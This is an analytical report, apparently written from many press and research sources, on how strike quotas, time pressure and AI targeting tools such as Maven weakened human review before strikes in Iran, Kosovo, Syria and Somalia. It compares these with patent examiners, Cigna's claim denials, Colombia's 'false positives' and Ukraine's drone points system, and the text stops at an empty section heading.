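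Ten people working twelve-hour days for two weeks would have had about an hour and 40 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while one person would have had ten minutes. The team's usual work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and the school operated openly, so a full team would have had a reasonable chance of finding it. Bloomberg's reporters say only that it is unclear whether the checks would have been enough. Nine more people would have made no difference if planners still did not consult them.

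The cuts fit the policy explanation better than the other two, because leaders removed the reviewers well before there was a deadline to meet. Hegseth had little patience with restrictions, and shortly after the war began he criticized "stupid rules of engagement" (Michigan Public, 2026). In November, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced an article of impeachment that linked the staff cuts and the removal of senior military lawyers to the deaths in Minab, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Says Trump Ordered All Military Operations*. This allegation concerns weakened safeguards and does not show that Hegseth knew about this particular error.

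It is also unclear whether the command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that US doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. If the agencies did vet the school, the failure looks more like poor checking by the people with the best information than like haste.

### The targeter who kept clicking "accept"

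GZERO Media relays Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was once skeptical of the software but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". As told there, the story is better evidence of habit than of pressure. Manson mentions no deadline, no superior asking for more targets and no penalty for rejecting one. The targeter's behavior changed after his opinion of the software improved, as one would expect if he had come to trust it or had fallen into a routine.

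Pressure may still have contributed. Manson says that, in general, the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check, and a man who could see little of why the machine had chosen a target would have needed time to find out. Knowing whether he clicked "accept" just as readily on quiet days would help show whether pressure played a part. The anecdote has no established connection to Minab, and it does not make clear whether he was approving real strikes or working in an exercise.

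### Unwelcome findings

Nobody has reported that an officer was penalized for holding or questioning an Iranian target. The closest case is that of Jeffrey Kruse, the general who led the DIA. In 2025 his agency found that US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities had not "obliterated" the country's capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim. Cohen's source says that press coverage of the finding angered Hegseth and the White House, and Kruse later lost his job.

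If the finding was the reason, Kruse lost his job over bad news about a strike that had already taken place, not for delaying one. An analyst at the DIA could still have concluded that contradicting leaders in wartime is risky. But nothing published shows that anyone kept quiet about the school for this reason, and the note in the unconnected tool dates from six years before the dismissal.

The episode may have affected what happened after Minab. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, leaders had not ordered the third stage, a wider review of the intelligence that the DIA almost always carries out. One source told Cohen that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third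 stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

Central Command also let only a handful of officers read its interviews with the service members involved, so commanders who were still striking Iran could not learn from the mistake in any detail.

### The UN finding and the unreleased report

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Kayhan, the mission believed the United States knew of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

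The finding is not binding. It concerns a state's responsibility and does not settle whether haste, software or policy caused the failure. The part about recklessness is consistent with CNN's account of the warnings, but someone can know that data are old without knowing that a target is a school. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

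The Pentagon has given no detailed explanation of the strike. According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson said on March 10 that the Defense Department would release a full report. An Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress the inquiry was nearly complete but "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The base may explain the military's interest in the area, but a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years.

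In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report on the strike until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still not public. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

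## Target goals and strike pressure in Kosovo, Syria and Somalia

In Gaza and Iran, the demand for more strikes came at the same time as new software, so it is hard to tell which weakened the checks. Older American campaigns help separate their effects. The 1999 air war over Kosovo predates AI targeting, and the campaign against the Islamic State in Syria ran for about three years before it had such software. Somalia is harder to judge because Maven's computer vision was introduced there in the same year that the White House loosened the rules on strikes.

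### The rush for targets in Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to stop Serbian forces' abuses against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, and expected to finish within a few days. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study for the US Air Force by the think tank RAND, describes a "frenetic rush" for more targets when the bombing went on longer. Planners looked for targets that NATO's political leaders would approve quickly and easily.

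General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, reportedly set a goal of 2,000 targets, a number some of his staff considered arbitrary. If so, he set a quota for the people who find targets but not for the pilots, since a listed target need not be struck. The director of the air operations center in Italy recalled having 850 or 900 possible targets but no authority to hit them.

Authority to strike targets in the Kosovo campaign was hard to get because NATO's 19 members acted only by unanimous agreement and its leaders wanted almost no civilian casualties. By about the eighth week, according to Lambeth, planners were submitting the same targets two or three nights in a row with different aimpoints. Approval was slow and often strict, unlike the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, but reviewers still approved a strike on a wrong building.

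### How the Chinese embassy passed review

On May 7, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target, about 300 meters away, was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress that July in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

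The CIA had a street address for the directorate but needed coordinates. In mid-April an officer checked three maps, but none showed the directorate or the embassy's current location. The officer then estimated the directorate's position with a land-navigation technique that soldiers use to locate distant objects. The technique is too imprecise for aiming bombs, and it led the officer to the wrong building.

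The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning about the method, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had put into a database. Tenet called this check circular because it could not uncover the original error.

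Other staff checked for embassies, hospitals and similar places nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building several times and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them.

One intelligence officer came close to stopping the strike. He had heard about the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. He telephoned the task force in Naples on May 4 to say so, and that evening he found information that supported his doubt. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training, and he did not know that the building was already on the target list. When he returned on May 7 and learned that the strike was set for that night, he called Naples again, but the aircraft was already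 on its way. The people he reached thought he meant that the building might be a different, but still legitimate, part of the directorate.

Sagan warned about this kind of common-mode error. The reviewers may have carefully considered the building's military value or the size of the bomb, but their approval of its location was nominal. They trusted a database too readily, which resembles automation bias, but they had trusted a colleague's estimate in the same way.

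### Whether the target goal contributed

The best argument that pressure for targets contributed is that the CIA nominated the directorate. The agency did not normally assemble complete target files and had no written procedures for doing so. The directorate was the only target it selected in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Commanders who are short of targets have a reason to welcome nominations even from an agency with little practice in making them.

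Lambeth reports that the operations center had no smoothly running system for developing and reviewing targets until April 29, the 37th day of the war. The CIA officer had identified the wrong building as the directorate about two weeks earlier, before that system was in place. The center's first full list of prioritized targets came on day 47, two days after the embassy was bombed.

But the CIA had begun considering the directorate in March, when NATO still expected a short war. About three weeks passed between the mistaken estimate and the bombing, and asking someone who had recently served in Belgrade would have taken a few minutes. Tenet did not mention a target goal, a deadline for the file or a penalty for questioning it in his testimony. The officer with doubts failed to stop the strike because he did not know how urgent his doubts were, and his superiors do not seem to have discouraged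 him.

Tenet also refused to blame "stretched resources or time pressures". He was speaking about responsibility, which leaves open whether his staff were in a hurry. He did say that the agencies had neglected their databases for too long in order to support current operations, which is a slower kind of pressure. Keeping an address up to date brought little recognition, as careful checking does in a cell that headquarters judges by volume. This neglect began before the war, so Clark's goal cannot have caused it.

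Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre (1999) testified that he knew of no other strike in the campaign that had hit the wrong building for this reason. His testimony is some evidence that location checks did not generally break down under pressure, though a force is much more likely to discover that it has bombed an embassy than that it has bombed the wrong warehouse.

The demand for targets may help explain why the CIA nominated one at all, but it explains much less about why the reviews failed. If the goal had been 200 targets, the directorate might never have been put on the target list. If it had been, the same reviewers would probably have compared the same wrong coordinates and approved them.

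The CIA later fired the officer who had located the building and disciplined six others (Los Angeles Times, 2000). An error that nearly breaks relations with China is unusually likely to be traced to the person who made it. Reviewers had little reason to expect the same scrutiny if they made a mistake on an ordinary target.

### A strike cell that chose its own procedure

In Syria the reviews were short because the people who wanted a strike could often choose which review applied. In December 2021 The New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret cell run by Delta Force, an elite US Army unit. Between 2014 and 2019 the cell worked in three shifts around the clock, selecting buildings, vehicles and groups of people for attack (Democracy Now!, 2021). According to The New York Times, the cell carried out a significant part of the air war against the Islamic State.

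The cell sorted through drone video and reports from Kurdish and Syrian allies. According to The Week's account of *NYT* reporting, commanders let the highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force operator on duty, often a sergeant, order strikes. This put approval inside the cell that was looking for targets, so no separate office could send a target back. Low rank does not in itself make an approval nominal, since a sergeant who has watched a house for hours may know more about it than a general.

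Strikes planned in advance had to meet requirements meant to protect civilians. Troops under fire cannot wait for all of these to be met, so a claim of self-defense allowed a faster strike. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), officials told the Times that Talon Anvil improperly made this claim on many missions, even when the target was far from the fighting.

A cell can prefer the quicker route even without a quota. Suppose, using invented times, that the planned route takes six hours and the self-defense route ten minutes. In an eight-hour shift, a sergeant could complete one strike by the first route and dozens by the second. If nobody examines self-defense claims afterward, conscience is the sergeant's only reason to use the slower route and complete fewer strikes.

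Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the cell about its targets, senior CIA officials complained to special operations leaders, and some pilots refused to drop bombs. The pilots' refusals were effective checks because a pilot could withhold a bomb without the cell's agreement, whereas an analyst could only try to persuade the cell.

The protests reportedly went up the chain of command, where superiors ignored them. If those superiors knew that the cell was evading the safeguards, policy is part of the explanation. The published accounts do not establish how much each commander was told, or whether anyone suffered for objecting.

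There are also signs that scrutiny weakened over time. A former Air Force intelligence officer told the Times that he had seen so many civilian deaths that he became jaded and accepted them as part of the job. Before a strike mission over the town of Karama in March 2017, a Talon Anvil operator told the analysts in a chat room that all civilians had fled. An analyst who accepted that message would count everyone on the screen as an enemy and have little left to check.

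Automation bias can't account for the early years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation Airwars published with The Intercept, reports that Maven's computer vision reached Iraq and Syria only in December 2017. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated. The rate therefore began rising well before the software arrived.

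Lewis also said the rate was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. That comparison is less useful for identifying a cause, because the fighting in Syria moved into cities, where even careful strikes would kill more people. It is also uncertain whether the cell was under pressure from above. AlterNet's *'Stomach-wrenching' report exposes secret US strike command's high civilian death toll* (2021) quotes the Times as reporting that people who worked with the cell described a "rush to destroy enemies", but the haste may have come from the operators themselves. None of these accounts mentions a fixed number of strikes.

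*U.S. Strike Cells*, a reply from the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute on the law of war, disputes the Times's account of the cell and stresses how differently American and Russian forces fight. American forces can be far more careful than Russian forces and still misuse self-defense claims, so the comparison alone does not answer the officials' complaint. Mission records showing where friendly troops were at the time of each claim would be much better evidence.

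### The Pentagon's casualty files

Later in December 2021, The New York Times published a second investigation, based on the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. It described a pattern of faulty intelligence and rushed targeting that extended well beyond one secret cell. The public had previously seen mostly summaries of such incidents with little detail.

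The article also describes a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. Officials first said that it had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs, but it had killed ten members of one family. Talon Anvil's methods can't explain that strike, which took place in another country two years after the period covered by the reports on the cell. By the time the article appeared, the Pentagon had also ordered a new high-level investigation of a 2019 bombing in which the cell killed dozens of civilians in Syria. The military had concealed that bombing.

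The files have the same selection problem as the accident studies because they start from reports of harm. They are still valuable because the military wrote them for its own use, so an admission of haste in them is harder to dismiss than an anonymous critic's recollection.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The Airwars and Intercept investigation, published on November 18, 2026, compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the investigation's figures. The deaths per strike in the table are the deaths in those figures divided by the number of strikes.

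| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher tempo therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

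Even the rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), could be due to chance. If the true share had not changed, a gap this large would still appear roughly one time in four. The data are consistent with worse targeting but are not convincing evidence of it.

Maven could have contributed to the tempo, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up the process. Its contribution can't be measured from the strikes, because the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific ones, according to a US military spokesperson quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The investigation acknowledges this difficulty and does not claim that Maven caused the rise. It concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

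Early Maven models were also poor at detecting objects. In unfamiliar terrain their accuracy was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent, according to Manson's book. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. But if accuracy in Somalia was nearly as low, analysts would have had good reason not to rely on the software, and it is unlikely to have generated most of the extra strikes.

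The same investigation describes a clearer case of AI affecting an attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The commander had reason to hurry because the raid was under way about 300 meters from the vehicle, but Shabibi does not report what anyone did to find out who was inside.

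### Looser rules and more strikes

The main alternative to Maven as an explanation for strike pressure in Somalia is a decision by President Trump. In March 2017 he designated part of the country an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the change also widened the range of people US forces could target and reduced vetting by other agencies.

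We would expect these changes to produce both more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and the table shows both. Strikes certainly became more frequent after them. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 US strikes in Somalia during President Obama's eight years and 63 in 2019 alone.

The rules were loosened in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period contains fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones. If strikes and deaths climbed between March and December 2017, the rules probably mattered more than the software, while a rise only after December would strengthen the case against Maven. Two years of totals cannot show which happened, but a monthly count would.

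The casualty figures also vary greatly with the counter:

- US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in more than a decade of operations, as The Intercept (2020) reported.
- The think tank New America counted 6 to 31 in the 219 strikes of Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025).
- The new investigation's minimum is 79 in only two years.

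Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, yet the two periods in Airwars' investigation already add up to at least 104. This is probably because the investigation includes every alleged strike, while the lower estimate covers strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out. Hiiraan Online has criticized Airwars for attributing some strikes to American forces on the basis of vague references to "international partners". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information for the years before 2019, so a change in who was recording strikes could have affected the last year of the comparison.

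Like the death counts from Gaza, none of this shows how anyone reviewed a target, and civilians can die even when staff follow the rules. In April 2018, a US strike near El Buur killed a woman and her child after staff had spent months developing the target. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept acknowledged the deaths but found that staff had followed standard procedures, which, if correct, means the weakness lay in the procedures.

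Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of making a mistake there were lower. This suggests that reviewers could expect little penalty for errors, which would encourage quick approval with or without software. However, this is a general impression, not evidence about a particular reviewer.

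### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Source of pressure | Check weakened | Evidence for the link | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | A shortage of targets and Clark's reported goal | Verification of a building's location | Weak. The rush may explain the CIA's nomination. | Outdated databases and reviews that shared one source |
| Syria, 2014–2019 | A rush to strike, of uncertain origin | Review of planned strikes, avoided through self-defense claims | Moderate. Several kinds of insiders objected, mostly anonymously. | Leaders tolerated the evasion |
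| Somalia, 2015–2019 | Higher tempo after the 2017 rule change | The near-certainty standard and approval by senior officers | Weak for nominal approval, since the data measure deaths | Policy, with Maven as a possible contributor |

Kosovo and Syria show that approval can be nominal without AI. They are weaker evidence that quotas cause nominal approval, because reviewers had weeks to find the error in the only campaign with a reported numerical goal.

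A longer review would have helped more in Syria than in Belgrade. Requiring the Syria cell to use the slower procedure would have given analysts time to object and someone outside the cell the power to refuse. In Belgrade, three more weeks of comparing the same coordinates would have changed nothing, but a phone call to a diplomat who had visited the embassy could have prevented the strike.

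## What happens to approvals when institutions change quotas and rewards

The air campaigns show what reviewers did under pressure, but not what the same people would have done without it. No public study has measured how changing a targeting cell's quota or deadline affects its approvals. Researchers have studied similar changes in other institutions, and the best evidence comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted.

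### Less time for the same examiner

A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. She searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, for anything that resembles it. She spends an average of 19 hours on each application. The Patent Office sets the hours by technical field and pay grade, and cuts them by 10 to 15 percent at each promotion. Managers strongly encourage examiners to meet a quota of completed work every two weeks.

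Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million applications. They compared each examiner before and after promotion, so the result can't simply reflect lenient people reaching the higher grades. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so promoted examiners probably didn't just receive better inventions.

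| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 |

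Some of the increase in the last column may come from experience. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled separately for years of service, the total rise fell to 10.3 points, which is still large compared with an overall grant rate of 68 percent.

The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. The European and Japanese patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among inventions whose owners applied in the United States, Europe and Japan, a patent granted by a GS-14 examiner was 7 percentage points less likely to pass both foreign offices than one granted at GS-7. Suppose an examiner grants 58 of 100 applications, and half of those, or 29, would pass abroad. After her promotions she grants 68, and 43 percent of those, again 29, would pass. On these figures almost none of the ten extra patents would have survived the more thorough reviews. If the grant rate rose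 by 19 points instead of 10, about one in five of the extra patents would have. This calculation is rough because the foreign results cover only some of the patents and have a margin of error of about four points.

The examiners seem to have dropped the slowest part of the work. An examiner usually has to piece together several documents to reject an invention as obvious, and these rejections fell the most. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted.

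Weaker supervision could also explain the rise, since the last two promotions let examiners sign decisions without a superior's review. But the grant rate rose even after earlier promotions that didn't formally change oversight. It jumped at each promotion and later drifted down, by more than 5 points over nine years at GS-14. To produce that pattern, supervisors would have had to relax their scrutiny suddenly and then slowly restore it. Frakes and Wasserman think it more likely that examiners gradually learned to work with less time, though they concede that informal supervision may have loosened at the lower grades.

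This is good evidence that a shortage of time can produce approvals without adequate review even when there is no automation bias, because the examiners were judging applications written by people. It is weaker evidence about rewards, since the bonus and overtime system stayed the same after a promotion. The cuts were also from, for example, 20 hours to 10, and a cut from 20 minutes to 10 could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if 20 minutes was already too short for a real check.

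Other differences probably make targeting worse. The Patent Office checks a sample of its examiners' work for errors, and a court can cancel a bad patent years later. Applicants have a legal duty to disclose prior art they know about, whereas an enemy hides the evidence that a reviewer needs. Patent examiners also had years to adapt to a shorter allotment, but an air campaign may last only weeks. But conscience may make an officer more careful than an examiner.

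Patent law and the law of war also have different defaults. A patent examiner who can't give a reason for refusing an application has to grant it, so running out of time leads to approval. The law of war puts the burden of proof on the attacker, so reviewers in a cell that respected it should approve fewer doubtful buildings when they have less time. The patent result therefore applies best to a cell that has reversed the burden of proof, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch.

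The Patent Office knew about the problem. A consultant it hired reported in 2010 that examiners consistently asked for more time, and one junior examiner described "essentially fighting for my life". That year the office added two hours to every application, after leaving most allotments unchanged since 1976. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year, but the office would have to hire more staff or accept a longer queue. Its leaders had reasons to tolerate some errors, so policy and time pressure overlap as causes here too.

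### When refusal is the quicker decision

At the health insurer Cigna, the quick decision was to deny a claim. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PXDX, a system Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. An algorithm flags claims for tests or treatments that Cigna does not accept for the diagnosis, and company doctors then sign the denials in batches, according to a summary by Consumer Action (2023). Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* reports that a former Cigna doctor said "we literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took ten seconds.

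The 1.2-second figure is an average for more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, which took the doctors about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to company records quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. At the average speed, that would have taken him only 20 hours. Even if he had spent 160 hours, he would have had less than ten seconds per claim, too little to read a patient's file. Like the Israeli officer B., he may have had time to spare, but not enough to check each case properly.

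None of this shows how many denials were wrong. If a claim carries a code that the plan plainly excludes, a doctor may not need to open the file. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with correct diagnosis codes. The company also said it was incorrect to describe PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them.

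The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, then sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. The complaint relies on the same 1.2-second average, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

The policy explanation fits this case best. A former official who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that his team thought it might be in a legal gray zone, but the legal department approved it. The batches were thus part of the design, not just a bad habit among the doctors. Former employees also said the system focused on items costing a few hundred dollars, and that Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. Doctors could therefore expect to hear about few of their mistakes.

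The Cigna case lacks a comparison with the same doctors before PXDX, so it can't show how much the system changed their decisions. Together with the patent study, it suggests that people in a hurry are more likely to make whichever decision takes less work. An examiner needs reasons to refuse a patent but almost none to grant one, and a Cigna doctor could reportedly refuse hundreds of claims without opening a file. In a targeting cell, it would help to know whether an officer has to write an explanation when she approves a target or only when she returns it.

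Errors in targeting are even less likely than wrongly refused insurance claims to have consequences for the person who signed off. A patient at least learns that the insurer has refused her claim and can appeal, while the family of a man killed in an airstrike may never find out why he was on a list.

### Rewards for reported kills

People do not necessarily take more care when lives are at stake. In Colombia, after Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002, the army rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas with leave, medals, promotions and sometimes money. Some soldiers murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat, a practice Colombians call "false positives". *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) cites a UN estimate that as many as 5,000 people may have died this way.

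A secret army directive of November 2005 made the abuse easier. It set payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers collected them. It limited the number of rewards for top leaders but not for ordinary fighters. No superior had to authorize the operation beforehand, and intelligence produced afterward could justify the killing.

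The table gives the average number of incidents per municipality per year. The data come mainly from CINEP, a Jesuit research organization that collects press articles and reports from clergy and others on the ground.

| Type of incident | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008, rewards in force | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as guerrillas | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Government killings of actual rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |

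False positives rose thirteenfold, while killings of actual rebels hardly changed. But the rewards applied to the whole country at once, and other things changed in the same years, such as the guerrillas withdrawing to more remote areas. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared 893 municipalities. They expected the rewards to do the most harm where commanders had the most to gain from a high count and where courts were least likely to expose fraud.

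Colonels had the most to gain among commanders, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The army had given colonels command of brigades because it nearly tripled in size during the decade and ran short of generals. The study measured the weakness of local courts by complaints against judicial staff as a share of all complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999, before the rewards began.

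In simplified form, the statistical model is

ln(1 + *false positives*) = *β*₁(*rewards* × *colonels*) + *β*₂(*rewards* × *weak courts*) + municipality effects + year effects + controls.

The municipality effects remove lasting differences between places, and the year effects remove nationwide changes. *β*₁ and *β*₂ measure the additional rise in false positives in places with more colonels or weaker courts, respectively, while the rewards were in force. For the number of incidents, the estimates were 0.032 and 0.159.

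From these coefficients, the study estimates that there would have been 52 fewer incidents out of 750, or about 7 percent, if generals had led every brigade. There would have been 76 fewer, or about 10 percent, if every municipality had had the best possible score on the courts measure. These reductions look small beside a thirteenfold rise because the model's year effects absorb whatever the rewards did nationally. The model can estimate where the rewards did more harm than elsewhere, but not their total effect.

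Killings of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weak. They should have if the extra civilian deaths were accidents caused by harder fighting.

Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their estimates are not causal. The result for colonels is the less reliable one, because it shrinks by 30 to 50 percent when the model gives each municipality its own trend, and because colonels led almost no brigades in 2003 and 2004. After 2008 colonels commanded even more brigades, yet the difference disappeared, which is evidence against inexperience as the cause. But around that time the press also exposed the army's murder of 22 men from the town of Soacha. The government then withdrew the rewards, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. The drop could be due to smaller rewards, a greater risk of punishment or both.

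Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, testified that Colonel Peña, the commander of Brigade XI, set goals for killings and that those who missed their quota had to leave. After a general took over the brigade and investigated, its reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year. Borja had an obvious motive to blame his commander, but the drop in reported killings is independent of his testimony.

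These soldiers knew their victims were not guerrillas. The study is therefore evidence that rewarding volume can make people dishonest, and only indirect evidence about careless approval. A target analyst's equivalent of planting a rifle on a body would be to falsely record a building as a weapons store, and she could be fairly sure that nobody would inspect the rubble.

### Points confirmed by video

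Ukraine openly rewards its units for strikes but requires proof. Under the Army of Drones Bonus program, also called ePoints, a unit earns points for each Russian soldier it kills or incapacitates and each weapon or vehicle it destroys, and can exchange them for more drones in an online government marketplace. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," said Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of Brave1, the agency behind the program, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

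Ukrainian drone crews upload footage of a hit to Delta, a military communication platform, and receive points once the hit is confirmed, according to SOFX's *Ukraine Turns Drone Strikes Into a Game with New Digital Points System* (2025). The government sets how many points each kind of target is worth. In August 2025, a tank was worth 8 points and an enemy drone pilot 25, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, and the military ranked the best drone units every month.

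Officials said that 400 drone units were competing in the program, up from 95 in August, and had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. By 2026 about 95 percent of drone units were using the program, and it had delivered 181,000 items that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*. Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defense minister, calls the points a "direct incentive" in a statement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry has extended the points to snipers and air defense crews. The Philadelphia Inquirer's 2026 article describes the competition as part of the "video gamification of war".

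The casualty figures do not show that the points improved anything, because they come from the government that runs the program and include no comparison with similar units outside it. More units also joined, so total kills would have risen even if each unit had fought as before.

Checking every video looks feasible. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in one year, according to the President of Ukraine, whose office says each strike is on record. That is about 2,250 a day. At five minutes per video, reviewing a day's strikes would take 16 people working twelve-hour shifts. How well the check works depends on who does it and how many claims they reject.

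This case resembles military targeting more closely than the other cases do, because people are choosing what to strike in a war against an enemy who tries to deceive them. But many of the targets, such as tanks on a battlefield, are easier to judge than a militant at home, who looks like anyone else. The reward also goes to the unit as equipment, which may tempt an individual less than a promotion would, although a crew that depends on drones to stay alive could want them just as much.

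### Can a check after the strike offset the reward?

Withholding the reward for bad strikes is often not enough to prevent them. Suppose a confirmed hit earns 10 points, and a crew thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its target is valid. Even if verifiers catch every error, firing earns 6 points on average and holding fire earns none, so a crew that cares only about points will fire. It will hold fire only if the penalty for a wrong strike is more than 15 points. If verifiers catch only half the errors, the penalty for each one they catch has to be more than 40 points, because the crew earns points for the errors they miss.

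Scarcity encourages some restraint. A crew with three drones left may save one for a better target, even without a penalty. But the program gives its best scorers more drones, so they have less need for restraint.

The verifiers must also be able to tell whether the target was valid. Video of the Minab strike would have shown missiles hitting the building that planners had chosen, and a system that rewarded accurate hits would have counted it as a success. In Colombia, photographs exposed some frauds. One victim wore his boots on the wrong feet, and another had a gun's magazine inside his boot, which would have been very uncomfortable in combat. Yet by one estimate 98.5 percent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. Even the better courts there may seldom have punished anyone, so the predicted reduction of 10 percent probably understates what a strong check could achieve.

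A large enough reward can also damage the check. While Colombia's rewards were in force, complaints about the judiciary rose relative to other complaints in municipalities with more colonels, and there is evidence that some officers obstructed investigations. The people who confirm Ukraine's videos should therefore have no stake in any unit's score.

Ukraine could find out how its crews respond to the rewards, because the government changes the points it awards for targets from time to time and has a record of every strike. If it raised the reward for hitting an enemy drone pilot from 25 points to 40, and verifiers then rejected a larger share of claimed hits on pilots but not on tanks, the higher reward would be the likely reason.

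## Experiments on time pressure, accountability and trust in machines

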